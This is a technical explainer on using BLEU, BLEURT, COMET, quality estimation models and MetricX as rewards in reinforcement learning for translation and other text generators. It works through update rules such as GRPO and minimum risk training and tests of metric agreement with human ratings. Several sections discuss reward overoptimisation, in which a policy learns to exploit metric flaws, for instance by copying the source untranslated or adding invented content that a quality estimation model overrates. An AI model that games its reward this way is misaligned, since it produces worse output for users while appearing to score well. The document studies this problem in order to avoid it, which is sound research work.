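# BLEU and learned quality estimation as rewards for training text generators

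## Background: automatic scores, human judgements and training by reward

A text generator is a program that writes text in response to an input, such as a translation of a sentence, a summary of an article or an answer to a question. Current generators are mostly neural networks that produce one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers can train such a network by reinforcement learning. The network writes whole outputs, a scoring program gives each one a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scoring program can be BLEU, which dates from 2002 and counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human translation. Newer scores come from neural networks that predict how people would rate an output, and some of these, called quality estimation models, need no human translation. Most of the evidence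 on how these scores work as rewards comes from machine translation, where the annual WMT evaluation campaign has collected human judgements since 2006.

### From the next word to the whole output

Reinforcement learning is rarely the first stage. Developers begin with reference texts, that is, texts they take as correct or good answers, and train the network to predict each next word from the true words before it. For a reference w₁, …, w_T the quantity to minimise is

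−Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which is small when the network gives every reference word a high probability. This method has a lesson to offer at every word. A score for the whole output arrives only once, at the end, and an untrained network would almost never write anything that earns a useful one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of twenty words. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore started from a network that already predicted reference words well and only then moved gradually to training on a score.

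One of Ranzato and colleagues' two reasons for moving away from next-word training was exposure bias, their name for a mismatch between training and use. During training the network always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own, and its mistakes accumulate. An earlier remedy fed the network some of its own words during training but kept the reference words as targets. Ranzato and colleagues show how this can fail. In their example, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the network learns to write "walk" a second time.

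The other reason is that next-word training optimises a loss on single words, while researchers report BLEU, which scores complete outputs. Ordinary gradient training cannot optimise BLEU directly because BLEU is not differentiable. A slight change in the network's weights usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. Its simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, needs only the score of an output sampled from the network, and it works with any scoring function.

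Some vocabulary follows from this. The policy is the generator in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs y for a given input x. The reward r(x, y) is the number that an output receives. Training looks for the network weights θ that maximise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the training inputs and y sampled from the policy.

If the score compares the output with a reference, r takes the reference as a third argument. For example, if the policy writes one translation with probability 0.7 and reward 0.4, and another with probability 0.3 and reward 0.9, the expected reward is 0.55. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 raises it to 0.65, although neither translation has changed. There are too many possible outputs to sum over in practice, so the algorithm estimates the expectation from samples. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out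 that this makes the method slow, because the network has to generate text throughout training.

### Three families of score

N-gram overlap metrics compare the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) in an output with those in at least one reference. BLEU measures mainly how much of the output also occurs in the reference, and ROUGE, which is common in summarisation, has variants that measure how much of the reference the output recovers. BLEU was meant to spare researchers the time and expense of human evaluation. It involves no training and no model of meaning. If the reference reads "The drug is not safe for children", an output that drops "not" still contains six of the reference's seven words, while "This medicine is unsafe for kids" contains two. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* adds that a translation typically has millions of variations with the same BLEU score,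 not all of which are grammatical or sensible.

Learned metrics also need an output and a reference, but they use a neural network instead of counting. Developers train the network on outputs that people have rated, to predict the ratings of new ones. Because human ratings are scarce, the developers of BLEURT, one of the best-known learned metrics, trained its network on other data first. Google Research's *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* explains that they used millions of sentence pairs, made by randomly altering Wikipedia sentences and labelled using existing automatic measures, including BLEU. They then fine-tuned the network on human ratings. This report also refers often to COMET, another learned metric.

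Quality estimation (QE) models such as COMET-QE and CometKiwi also learn from human ratings, but they use only the source text and the output, so they can be used on text that nobody has translated yet. The categories of QE models and learned metrics overlap. UniTE, for example, is a single network that can score an output against the source, a reference, or both.

Researchers built all of these metrics to compare systems. *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, describes the usual test of a new metric, in which the metric is used to rank a set of translation systems and researchers check how well that ranking correlates with one from human assessors. Researchers still use the metrics mostly to rank systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that 36 teams entered that year's campaign,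 more than the budget for human evaluation could cover. The organisers used automatic scores to help choose the systems that people would rate, typically 18 per language pair, and the automatic ranking was the official result for the rest.

A metric must be more reliable to serve as a reward than to rank systems. A ranking averages scores over hundreds of passages from finished systems, so a metric can misjudge some passages badly and still put the systems in the right order. In training, each output is scored individually, and the policy moves towards outputs that the metric overrates.

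### How people rate text

Learned scores can be no better than the ratings they are trained on, and all scores, including BLEU, must ultimately be checked against human judgement. Researchers collect these judgements in several ways.

In direct assessment (DA), a rater sees one translation and gives it an overall score from 0 to 100. Graham and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for the ranking that WMT then used, in which raters ordered several translations from best to worst. A ranking does not show how much better one translation is than another, and the raters did not agree well. Between 2011 and 2014 their agreement was between 0.26 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, and individual raters agreed only moderately with their own earlier judgements. DA raters needed to know only the target language. DA was also cheap, at about 40 US dollars for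 a crowdsourced evaluation of one system, for one language direction and one criterion. WMT adopted DA as its official method in 2017.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained professional marks every error in a translation and gives each a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. The score is the sum of fixed weights for these errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a weight of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to identify individual errors. Raters mark at most five errors per segment (a sentence or short passage), so scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 25. A segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7.

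The rating method and the choice of raters can greatly change a ranking. Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate Chinese–English translations from WMT 2020. WMT's crowd workers had ranked one human translation last of the nine they rated. Professionals using MQM, which involves marking errors, ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. Marking errors doesn't fully explain the difference, since professionals who simply gave scores from 0 to 6 also ranked the two human translations highest. The raters' expertise seems to have mattered at least as much as the rating method. A metric trained on the crowd's ratings would presumably learn the crowd's preferences.

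Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) report in *Error Span Annotation* that MQM's need for experts makes it expensive. An MQM segment can cost up to about ten times as much as a DA segment, and some languages have no trained annotators to hire. They also note that the sum of error weights depends on length, so repeating a text and its translation doubles the penalty even though the quality is the same. Their own protocol, ESA, is a compromise in which raters mark major and minor errors without categories, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. On English–German, ESA agreed with WMT's MQM ratings on the order of 94.9% of 78 system pairs, the same rate as a fresh round of MQM. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), MQM and ESA are now the de facto gold standards at WMT, but many of the learned scores that researchers have used as rewards were trained on DA. COMET-QE exists in two versions,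 one trained on DA and one fine-tuned further on MQM.

None of the protocols removes the noise in human ratings. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated English–Japanese translations with one to four versions on the screen. Showing three versions at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and improved agreement, but two raters' scores for the same translation still differed by an average of 17 points out of 100, compared with 20 when they saw one version at a time.

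Outside translation, people mostly compare. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one; Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chat models, works this way. To get a score for a single answer out of such choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training fits a network r that makes the observed choices likely. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, whereas a DA or MQM score is intended to be meaningful on its own.

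### When the reward rises and quality falls

Every automatic score is a stand-in for human judgement, and training on the score exploits cases where the two disagree. This can lead to overoptimisation, where the reward keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats overoptimisation as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which says, in its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) dates that wording to 1996, though the economist Charles Goodhart's own paper appeared in 1975. Many writers call overoptimisation reward hacking, although strictly that term covers any exploitation of a flawed objective.

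COMET-QE can score a wrong translation above a correct one. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to score three translations of a Chinese heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. The correct English translation got 2.84. A version that added an invented list of rules, such as never drinking alone, got 5.60, and one in German instead of English got 4.58. He, Wang and colleagues found such misjudgements to be rare, and a few would hardly affect a ranking of systems. But a policy that samples many outputs and learns from the best-scoring ones will sooner or later produce some that are misjudged, and training will then reward it for producing more.

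Training on a score that agrees with human judgements of ordinary outputs can improve a policy for some time. Overoptimisation sets in as the policy produces text less like the text on which the score was reliable.

### Quality estimation and the reward models of chat systems

Developers of chat systems face the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's choices between answers, fit a network called a reward model to predict those choices, and train the chat model to raise the reward model's score. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, just as a QE model takes a source and a translation, and both predict a human judgement without seeing a correct answer. He et al. drew on this similarity and used QE models as the reward models for a translation system.

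Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are closely related but that their developers rarely read each other's work. By his account, researchers used BLEU and similar scores as rewards from about 2015 and learned metrics a few years later, while RLHF developed separately. The 2020 work that brought RLHF to summarisation compared ROUGE with its human preference data but did not use the learned metrics of the time. Gehrmann also examined up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of the citations he counted went from one field to the other. The count is rough because he assigned cited papers to a field by words such as "metric" or "reward" in their titles or abstracts, and a paper on quality estimation may contain neither.

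He also tried CometKiwi, a 2022 QE model with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation cases of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. On translations out of English, it matched or beat two far larger general models from 2024. For English into Chinese, it was right in 86% of cases, against 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B. For English into German, it scored 68%, close to Aya's 69% and above GPT-4o's 61%. It did poorly on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, where GPT-4o scored 71% and 77%.

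QE models and chat systems' reward models differ mostly in scope. A QE model judges one task, while a chat system's reward model has to score many and also reflect its owner's policies, such as which requests to refuse, so it transfers less easily between organisations. Gehrmann wants the two communities to share methods but not to merge, because a metric used as a training target can no longer be trusted as an independent measure of the result.

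## How each score is computed and becomes a policy update

One short example is enough to follow a score from the text to the training step. The German source is "der Ausschuss lehnte den Vorschlag am Montag ab", and the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal on Monday". Suppose the policy samples four outputs:

- A: "the committee rejected the plan on Monday"
- B: "the committee approved the proposal on Monday"
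- C: "on Monday the panel turned down the proposal"
- D: the German sentence, copied unchanged

A is close, using "plan" as a near-synonym of "proposal". B reverses the meaning. C is a correct translation that uses different words in a different order, and D is not a translation.

### BLEU on a single sentence

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Repeating a common word can inflate this share. If the reference contains "the" twice, the output "the the the the the the the" has a unigram precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore counts each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, which lowers the precision in this example to 2/7.

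Writing pₙ for the clipped precision at length n, the score is

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)),

that is, the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty BP. If the output has c words and the reference r words, then

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

The brevity penalty exists because leaving words out does not lower precision. "The committee rejected the proposal" has a precision of 1 at every n-gram length, although it omits the day. It has five words and the reference has seven, so its penalty is exp(1 − 7/5) = 0.670, which is also its score. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to train chat models in *BLEUBERI* and found that neither the precisions nor the penalty alone agreed well with people's choices between answers.

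Output A shares six of its seven words with the reference, four of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four four-word sequences. The geometric mean of 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4 is 0.489. Output C shares five of its eight words and two of its seven pairs, but no triples. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so this correct translation gets the same score as the copied German.

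BLEU was designed to score whole test sets, where counts are summed over hundreds of sentences and a precision of zero is rare. Training needs a score for each output, because a single score for a whole batch gives only a weak, averaged signal, as Filipek (2025) points out in *TensorBLEU*. Zero precisions are more common in single sentences, so programs that compute BLEU per sentence smooth the precisions. A common method, BLEU+1, adds one to both the number of matches and the total for every n-gram length above 1. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) credits this method to Lin and Och (2004) and uses 1 minus the smoothed BLEU as a training loss.

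With BLEU+1, A's precisions become 6/7, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and its score rises to 0.592. C's precisions become 5/8, 3/8, 1/7 and 1/6, and its score becomes 0.273. D stays at 0 because BLEU+1 doesn't smooth the single-word precision, and none of D's German words occur in the reference. If D and the reference had shared a name, a number or a full stop, D would have scored above 0.

Output B scores 0.592, the same as A. Each output differs from the reference in one word, the fifth in A and the third in B. In a seven-word sentence, these positions are equally far from the two ends, so each change breaks the same number of n-grams. The meaning of the new word doesn't affect the score, so "the committee rejected the banana on Monday" also gets 0.592. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) calls such unmatched phrases the grey zone of BLEU,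 because BLEU cannot distinguish a harmless substitution from one that changes the whole meaning. A second reference containing "turned down" would raise C's score, because BLEU accepts a match with any reference, but it would not separate A from B.

### BLEURT and COMET

BLEURT replaces the counting with BERT, a neural network that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. As Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, describe it, BERT takes the reference and the output together as one input and returns a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). It also returns one vector v for a special marker that stands for the pair as a whole. A single linear layer turns this vector into the score,

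score = w · v + b.

Training adjusts w, b and all of BERT's weights to minimise the average squared difference between BLEURT's score and the human rating. BLEURT does not take the source text as input.

This formula does not confine the score to a fixed range, so a BLEURT score of 0.5 does not mean that a translation is half right. Shu and colleagues measured BLEURT scores on translations from ordinary systems and found a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.48.

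Before training on human ratings, BLEURT trains on altered Wikipedia sentences, which is relevant to output B. Sellam and colleagues altered the sentences by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, by translating sentences into another language and back, and by deleting words. BLEURT was trained to predict several labels for these sentences, including scores such as BLEU and a classifier's prediction of whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. "The committee approved the proposal" contradicts "the committee rejected the proposal", so BLEURT has at least been trained on the distinction that BLEU misses, though it may still get a particular reversal wrong.

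COMET differs in two ways. It also takes the source as input, and it encodes the texts separately. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, pass the source, the output and the reference one by one through XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on text in many languages. The encoder has several layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. COMET takes a weighted combination across the layers, with weights that it learns, and then averages over the tokens. Each text ends up as a single vector: s for the source, h for the output (the "hypothesis") and r for the reference. COMET joins six vectors end to end,

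x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h − s|; |h − r|],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element and |·| takes absolute values element by element. A small feed-forward network maps x to the score, and the training loss is again the squared difference from a human judgement. The products and differences show the network where the output departs from the source and from the reference. Rei and colleagues left out the plain source vector s because adding it helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and there by a negligible amount.

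The same framework can learn different kinds of judgement. Rei and colleagues trained one version on MQM scores and another on HTER, which measures how much editing a person needed to correct the output. A further version learns to rank outputs by moving better ones closer to the source and the reference, and converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1. The regression versions have no built-in limits on their scores, and He and colleagues' COMET-QE scores for the whisky heading were all above 2.

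Separate encoding may make COMET less sensitive to a single wrong word. BLEURT's network can compare "approved" directly with "rejected" while it processes the pair, whereas COMET compares only averages over whole sentences, where the wrong word is one of seven.

### COMET-QE and the hybrid MetricX-24

In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) turned COMET into a quality estimation model. They removed the reference from the input, leaving the output and its comparison with the source, and shrank the feed-forward network to match. They also moved to a larger version of XLM-RoBERTa and trained separate regression models on DA, MQM and HTER.

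The architecture suggests why such a model might overrate output D. If the output is a copy of the source, h and s are the same vector, and |h − s| is zero in every element. In the training data, small differences presumably went with good translations. The input also doesn't specify the target language, so a copy can look like a translation that preserves all of the source's meaning. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found current QE models giving high scores to copied sources.

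MetricX-24, Google's entry in the 2024 WMT comparison of metrics, is a hybrid metric that can score with or without a reference using the same weights. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, built it on mT5-XXL, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters. The input is a single text with its parts labelled "source:", "candidate:" and "reference:". The training data mixes three formats: source and output, output and reference, or all three. For quality estimation, the input omits the reference. The mixture can also help the model learn when to rely less on a poor reference.

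Training has two stages, both with a squared-error loss. In the first, the targets are DA ratings, which the developers normalise for each rater because raters use the scale differently. In the second, most of the targets are MQM scores, which are better but cover only a few language pairs. When Juraska and colleagues used only MQM scores in this stage, the model agreed less with human ratings on the other languages, so they mixed in one DA rating, converted to the MQM scale, for every four MQM scores. The finished model predicts a number from 0 to 25, where 0 is best. Reversing the sign turns this number into a reward, which Liu and colleagues range from −25 to 0. For example, if a rater would mark one major error in B, an accurate prediction would be 5 and the reward −5.

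Juraska and colleagues also added artificial bad translations to the training data, since real systems seldom produce the worst kinds. Empty outputs, random words, and fluent sentences unrelated to the source were all labelled 25, the worst score. Truncated translations were labelled between 5 and 25. The previous version, MetricX-23, had rated a truncated translation worse than the intact one in only 58% of test pairs, and a translation written out twice worse than the single one in 38%. With a reference in the input, the new hybrid did so in 96% and 99%. These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because the developers damaged the test translations in the same way as the training ones. However, their final training data did not include doubled translations, so the gain there does not come just from memorising a pattern. Their list of artificial faults does not include copied sources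 or translations into the wrong language.

Google kept the hybrid design the following year. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that a version trained only with references did slightly better, but that the team preferred the hybrid as its main entry because many test sets had no references.

### From scores to advantages

A raw score does not yet tell the policy whether to make an output more or less likely. Many recent studies settle this by comparing the outputs for one input with each other. The group-relative advantage of output k is

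Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where G is the number of outputs in the group and std is the standard deviation. A positive value makes the output more likely, a negative value less likely. The BLEU scores of the four outputs have a mean of 0.364 and a standard deviation of 0.247, so output A gets (0.592 − 0.364)/0.247 = +0.92.

For comparison, suppose a QE model gives the four outputs invented scores of 0.86, 0.55, 0.84 and 0.80. It scores the reversal low and the paraphrase high, but it also scores the copy high, which is the weakness just described.

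| Output | BLEU | Advantage from BLEU | QE score (invented) | Advantage from QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near-synonym | 0.592 | +0.92 | 0.86 | +0.78 |
| B: reversed meaning | 0.592 | +0.92 | 0.55 | −1.71 |
| C: correct paraphrase | 0.273 | −0.37 | 0.84 | +0.62 |
| D: copied source | 0 | −1.47 | 0.80 | +0.30 |

BLEU reinforces the reversed translation (B) as strongly as the good one and makes the correct paraphrase less likely. The QE model makes B less likely and the paraphrase more likely, but it also reinforces the untranslated copy (D). D ranks third of four, yet its advantage is positive because B's very low score pulls the mean below D's score. Without B in the group, D would score below the mean and receive a negative advantage.

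### Five update rules

All the rules below change the probabilities of sampled outputs, and none requires a differentiable score. Policy gradient, minimum risk training and GRPO raise an average of the reward. Best-of-k fine-tuning uses the reward only to pick the best output. The contrastive margin uses it to pick the best and worst outputs and to set how strongly the policy should prefer the best to the worst.

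**Policy gradient.** The expected reward J(θ) is a sum over outputs of probability times reward, and only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) ∇log p(y | x)].

REINFORCE samples an output and moves the model's weights in the direction that makes that output more likely, in proportion to its reward. Because log p(y | x) is a sum over the words of the output, the reward scales every word's term equally. If B receives a high reward, the update makes "approved" more likely along with "on Monday".

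BLEU rewards are never negative, so plain REINFORCE makes A, B and C more likely when it samples them and makes no update when it samples D. With MetricX rewards between −25 and 0, it makes nearly every sampled output less likely. These effects even out over many samples because the probabilities must sum to one, but with few samples the updates are noisy. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, such as an average of recent rewards. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled output, because E[∇log p(y | x)] is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the expectation is zero.

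**Minimum risk training.** Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sample a set S of translations for each source and treat it as if it contained every possible output. Within S they rescale the probabilities,

Q(y) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, with the sum over all y′ in S,

and minimise the risk, Σ Q(y) · (−r(y)). Working out the gradient gives an update in the direction

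α Σ Q(y) (r(y) − r̄) ∇log p(y | x),

where r̄ is the average reward under Q. The baseline thus comes with the method. Shen and colleagues found that 100 samples per source worked well and that more brought no significant gain.

The constant α controls how much the policy's probabilities affect the weights in Q. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* uses α = 0.005, following Shen and colleagues. With this value, an output about 22,000 times as probable as another gets only 5% more weight, so unlikely outputs count almost as much as likely ones. If Q is 1/4 for each of the four example outputs, the BLEU differences r(y) − r̄ are +0.23, +0.23, −0.09 and −0.36. These differences favour the same outputs as the advantages in the table, but they are not divided by the standard deviation.

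Shen and colleagues also put the reference into S. Its BLEU score is 1, which raises the average in the example to 0.49. A and B drop to 0.10 above the average, C falls to 0.22 below it, and the reference is 0.51 above it. Much of the update then teaches the policy to write the reference, as ordinary next-word training does.

**Best-of-k fine-tuning.** Here the policy samples k outputs, the score selects the best one, y*, and the policy trains on it as if it were a reference:

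L = −log p(y* | x).

A well-known version, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), repeats this cycle of sampling, selection and training. Liu and colleagues compared their own method with a single round at k = 32. Training uses only the top-ranked samples, so rescaling the reward has no effect if the ranking stays the same.

Under BLEU, A and B tie for first place, so if the program breaks ties at random, the policy learns the reversed translation half the time. Under the invented QE scores, A wins, so the copy's high score does no harm. But if the policy had sampled only B and D, the copy would have won, and the policy would have imitated it with full weight. Another weakness of this loss, noted by Shu and colleagues, is that the policy can reduce it just by becoming more confident, without changing which output it prefers.

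**Contrastive margin.** Shu and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the best-scoring output y⁺ and the worst-scoring output y⁻ of a group:

L = max(0, m − s(y⁺) + s(y⁻)), with m = λ (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

Here s(y) is the policy's unnormalised score for an output and λ is a constant. The loss is zero once s(y⁺) exceeds s(y⁻) by at least the margin m, which grows with the difference in reward. With the QE scores, the pair is A against B, which is the comparison the policy needs to learn from, and D is not used. With BLEU, D is the worst output, and the choice between A and B as the best is again arbitrary.

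An older rule of this type compares the best-scoring output with its competitor, the most likely of the other outputs under the policy. Shu and colleagues found this rule unstable with BLEURT because it penalises the competitor even when the competitor's reward is high. In the example, the competitor might be C, and lowering C's probability in favour of A could leave D as the most likely output. Their own rule avoids this by penalising only the worst-scoring output. It also saves memory, because the contrastive margin needs the policy's probabilities for only two candidates, while minimum risk training needs them for every candidate, at least ten in practice.

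**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimisation uses the advantages Aₖ directly. For each input, Liu and colleagues maximise

(1/G) Σₖ min(ρₖ Aₖ, clip(ρₖ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₖ) − β · KL.

The ratio ρₖ is the current probability of output k divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. At the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, and the first term gives a policy gradient with Aₖ in place of the reward. The clipping limits how far one group of samples can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, raising A's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, and neither does lowering D's by more than 20% if D's advantage is negative. The last term penalises the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. For a sampled output, the penalty is q − log q − 1, where q is the frozen model's probability divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when the two models agree. Liu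 and colleagues used ε = 0.2, β = 0.01 and groups of eight outputs.

GRPO has a property that matters for comparing rewards. Suppose a score is too generous by the same amount b for every output of one input, so that each rₖ becomes rₖ + b. The mean also rises by b, each difference from the mean stays the same, and so does the standard deviation:

((rₖ + b) − (mean + b)) / std = (rₖ − mean) / std = Aₖ.

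Adding the same number to all the rewards for a sentence doesn't change the advantages, because the mean shifts by the same amount. Multiplying the rewards by the same positive number has no effect either, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. A QE model may therefore rate all translations of easy sentences too highly, or score from −25 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, without changing the advantages. The contrastive margin does depend on the scale. Shu and colleagues set its margin parameter to 0.3 for smoothed BLEU and 0.1 for BLEURT.

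Subtracting the group mean does not remove a bias towards one kind of output. If the invented QE model had scored the copy 0.50 instead of 0.80, the copy's advantage would have been −1.15. Overrating the copy by 0.30 raises its advantage to +0.30, even if the model overrates copies by the same amount on every input. If the policy comes to copy every time, all the outputs in a group are the same, so every difference from the mean is zero and the rewards cannot move the policy away from copying.

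Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because it discards how far apart the scores are. Four outputs with scores of 0.84, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.85 receive advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as outputs with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. When the outputs are nearly equal in quality, the policy may learn mostly from noise in the score.

### Ties, smoothness and cost

BLEU produces many ties because two outputs get the same smoothed score if they differ only in a few n-grams that match nothing in the reference. Ties were common for Shu and colleagues, who took their candidates from beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable outputs and tends to return near-copies of the same sentence. A tied group adds nothing to the policy update, so the effective number of training examples was much smaller than the batch. GRPO samples outputs randomly, which makes them more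 varied and should produce fewer ties.

Two candidates almost never get the same learned score, because any change of wording moves the score a little. Shu and colleagues attribute the steadier training they saw with BLEURT to this smoothness. The score on validation data rose steadily with BLEURT as the reward but was less stable with smoothed BLEU, where the top candidate's score on Japanese–English peaked after about 2,000 iterations. They tested only their update rule, so the comparison is modest evidence about GRPO or minimum risk training.

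Even with a smooth metric, not every small difference is meaningful. Shu and colleagues constructed two translations that differed only in a basketball player's surname, and BLEURT gave them clearly different scores. Training also requires reinforcement learning, because although the learned metric is a differentiable network, the policy outputs a sequence of sampled words, and gradients cannot pass back through the sampling.

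BLEU is much faster to compute than a learned reward model. Chang and colleagues timed several scores on a single example, averaged over 100 runs. SacreBLEU, a standard BLEU program, took 0.0008 seconds, a chat reward model with 8 billion parameters took 0.0393 seconds, and one with 27 billion took 0.0732 seconds. From these timings, they state that BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion model. Scoring 1,024 outputs one at a time, the batch size in Liu and colleagues' runs, would take about 0.8 seconds with SacreBLEU and 40 seconds with the 8-billion model. The BLEU program that Chang and colleagues used in training was slower, at 0.0048 seconds, or about eight times faster than the 8-billion model. Scoring many outputs at once on a graphics processor (GPU) would probably narrow the gap further. Smaller QE models such as CometKiwi should also need less compute than the reward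 models in this test, but MetricX-24 is larger than the 8-billion model.

BLEU can also be computed on a GPU. Filipek's program counts n-grams for a whole batch in parallel, using the policy's token IDs instead of words. On 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens each, it took 0.019 seconds on an Nvidia A100, compared with 0.764 seconds for a common BLEU program on a CPU. Filipek cautions that these scores depend on how the policy splits words into tokens, so they can serve as a reward but not as a published result.

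A learned metric also takes up memory, since it has to share the hardware with the policy. Shu and colleagues trained on 16 GPUs with the smaller version of BLEURT, and 1,000 iterations took about 80 minutes. BLEU doesn't need this memory, but it does need a reference for every training input, and none of these timings includes obtaining the references.

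## Testing a score against human judgement before training on it

Before training on a score, a developer can check it against outputs that people have already rated. Two published checks of BLEU used different kinds of text and different definitions of "agreement with humans", and their results seem to conflict. In 2022 the organisers of WMT's annual comparison of metrics told researchers to stop using BLEU. In a 2025 test on chat answers, BLEU agreed with people almost as often as a reward model with 27 billion parameters.

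### Three meanings of agreement

System-level agreement, the usual test of a metric, compares the metric's ranking of whole systems with a human ranking. Pooled agreement measures whether the outputs people rate higher also get higher scores when outputs for many inputs are compared in a single list. Same-input agreement compares only outputs for the same input, such as several translations of one sentence.

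A score can do well on one of these and fail on another. Here are invented ratings and scores for two translations of an easy sentence and two of a hard one:

| Output | Human rating | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, better translation | 90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Easy sentence, worse translation | 80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Hard sentence, better translation | 50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Hard sentence, worse translation | 40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

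The four outputs form six pairs. Score X correctly orders the four pairs whose outputs come from different sentences but misorders the two pairs whose outputs come from the same sentence, so its pooled agreement is 67% and its same-input agreement is 0%. Score Y has a pooled agreement of 33% and a same-input agreement of 100%.

GRPO and best-of-k fine-tuning compare only outputs for the same input, so the relevant test is how well a score agrees with human judgement when comparing those outputs. If the two translations of each sentence form a group, GRPO gives the worse one an advantage of +1 and the better one −1 under score X, and does the opposite under score Y. Best-of-k would train on the worse translations under X and the better ones under Y.

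*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) includes an extreme case of score X among its baselines. SENTINEL-SRC is a network that reads only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. If GRPO used that score as its reward, every advantage would be zero. Yet the score can agree somewhat with human judgements when translations of different sentences are pooled, because difficult sentences tend to get worse translations.

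WMT now uses one measure for systems and another for translations of the same source. The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives a p-value for the claim that one is better, first from the human ratings (p_h) and then from the metric's scores (p_m). The measure is the average over all pairs of

1 − |p_h − p_m|,

so a metric loses little for reversing two systems that people could hardly tell apart.

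The same-source measure compares every pair of translations of the same source. A pair counts as correct if the metric scores and the human ratings give the same order, or if both are tied. Learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so evaluators treat differences below a threshold as ties and choose the threshold that gives the metric its best result. When human ratings are rarely tied, random guessing scores about 0.5.

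Both measures ignore part of what GRPO uses. The size of an advantage depends on how far apart the scores in a group are, but a score can have perfect same-input accuracy and still badly distort those distances. Best-of-k uses only the top-scoring output, but a score that orders the poor outputs well can get a high accuracy even if it ranks the wrong output first.

### What the WMT comparisons found

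*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics with experts' MQM ratings of translated news, social media posts, e-commerce texts and chats, both for whole systems and for single segments. Its subtitle states the conclusion: "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) tested metrics on translations from English into Spanish and German and from Japanese into Chinese, and found that neural metrics fine-tuned on human ratings still performed well, even on translations by large language models.

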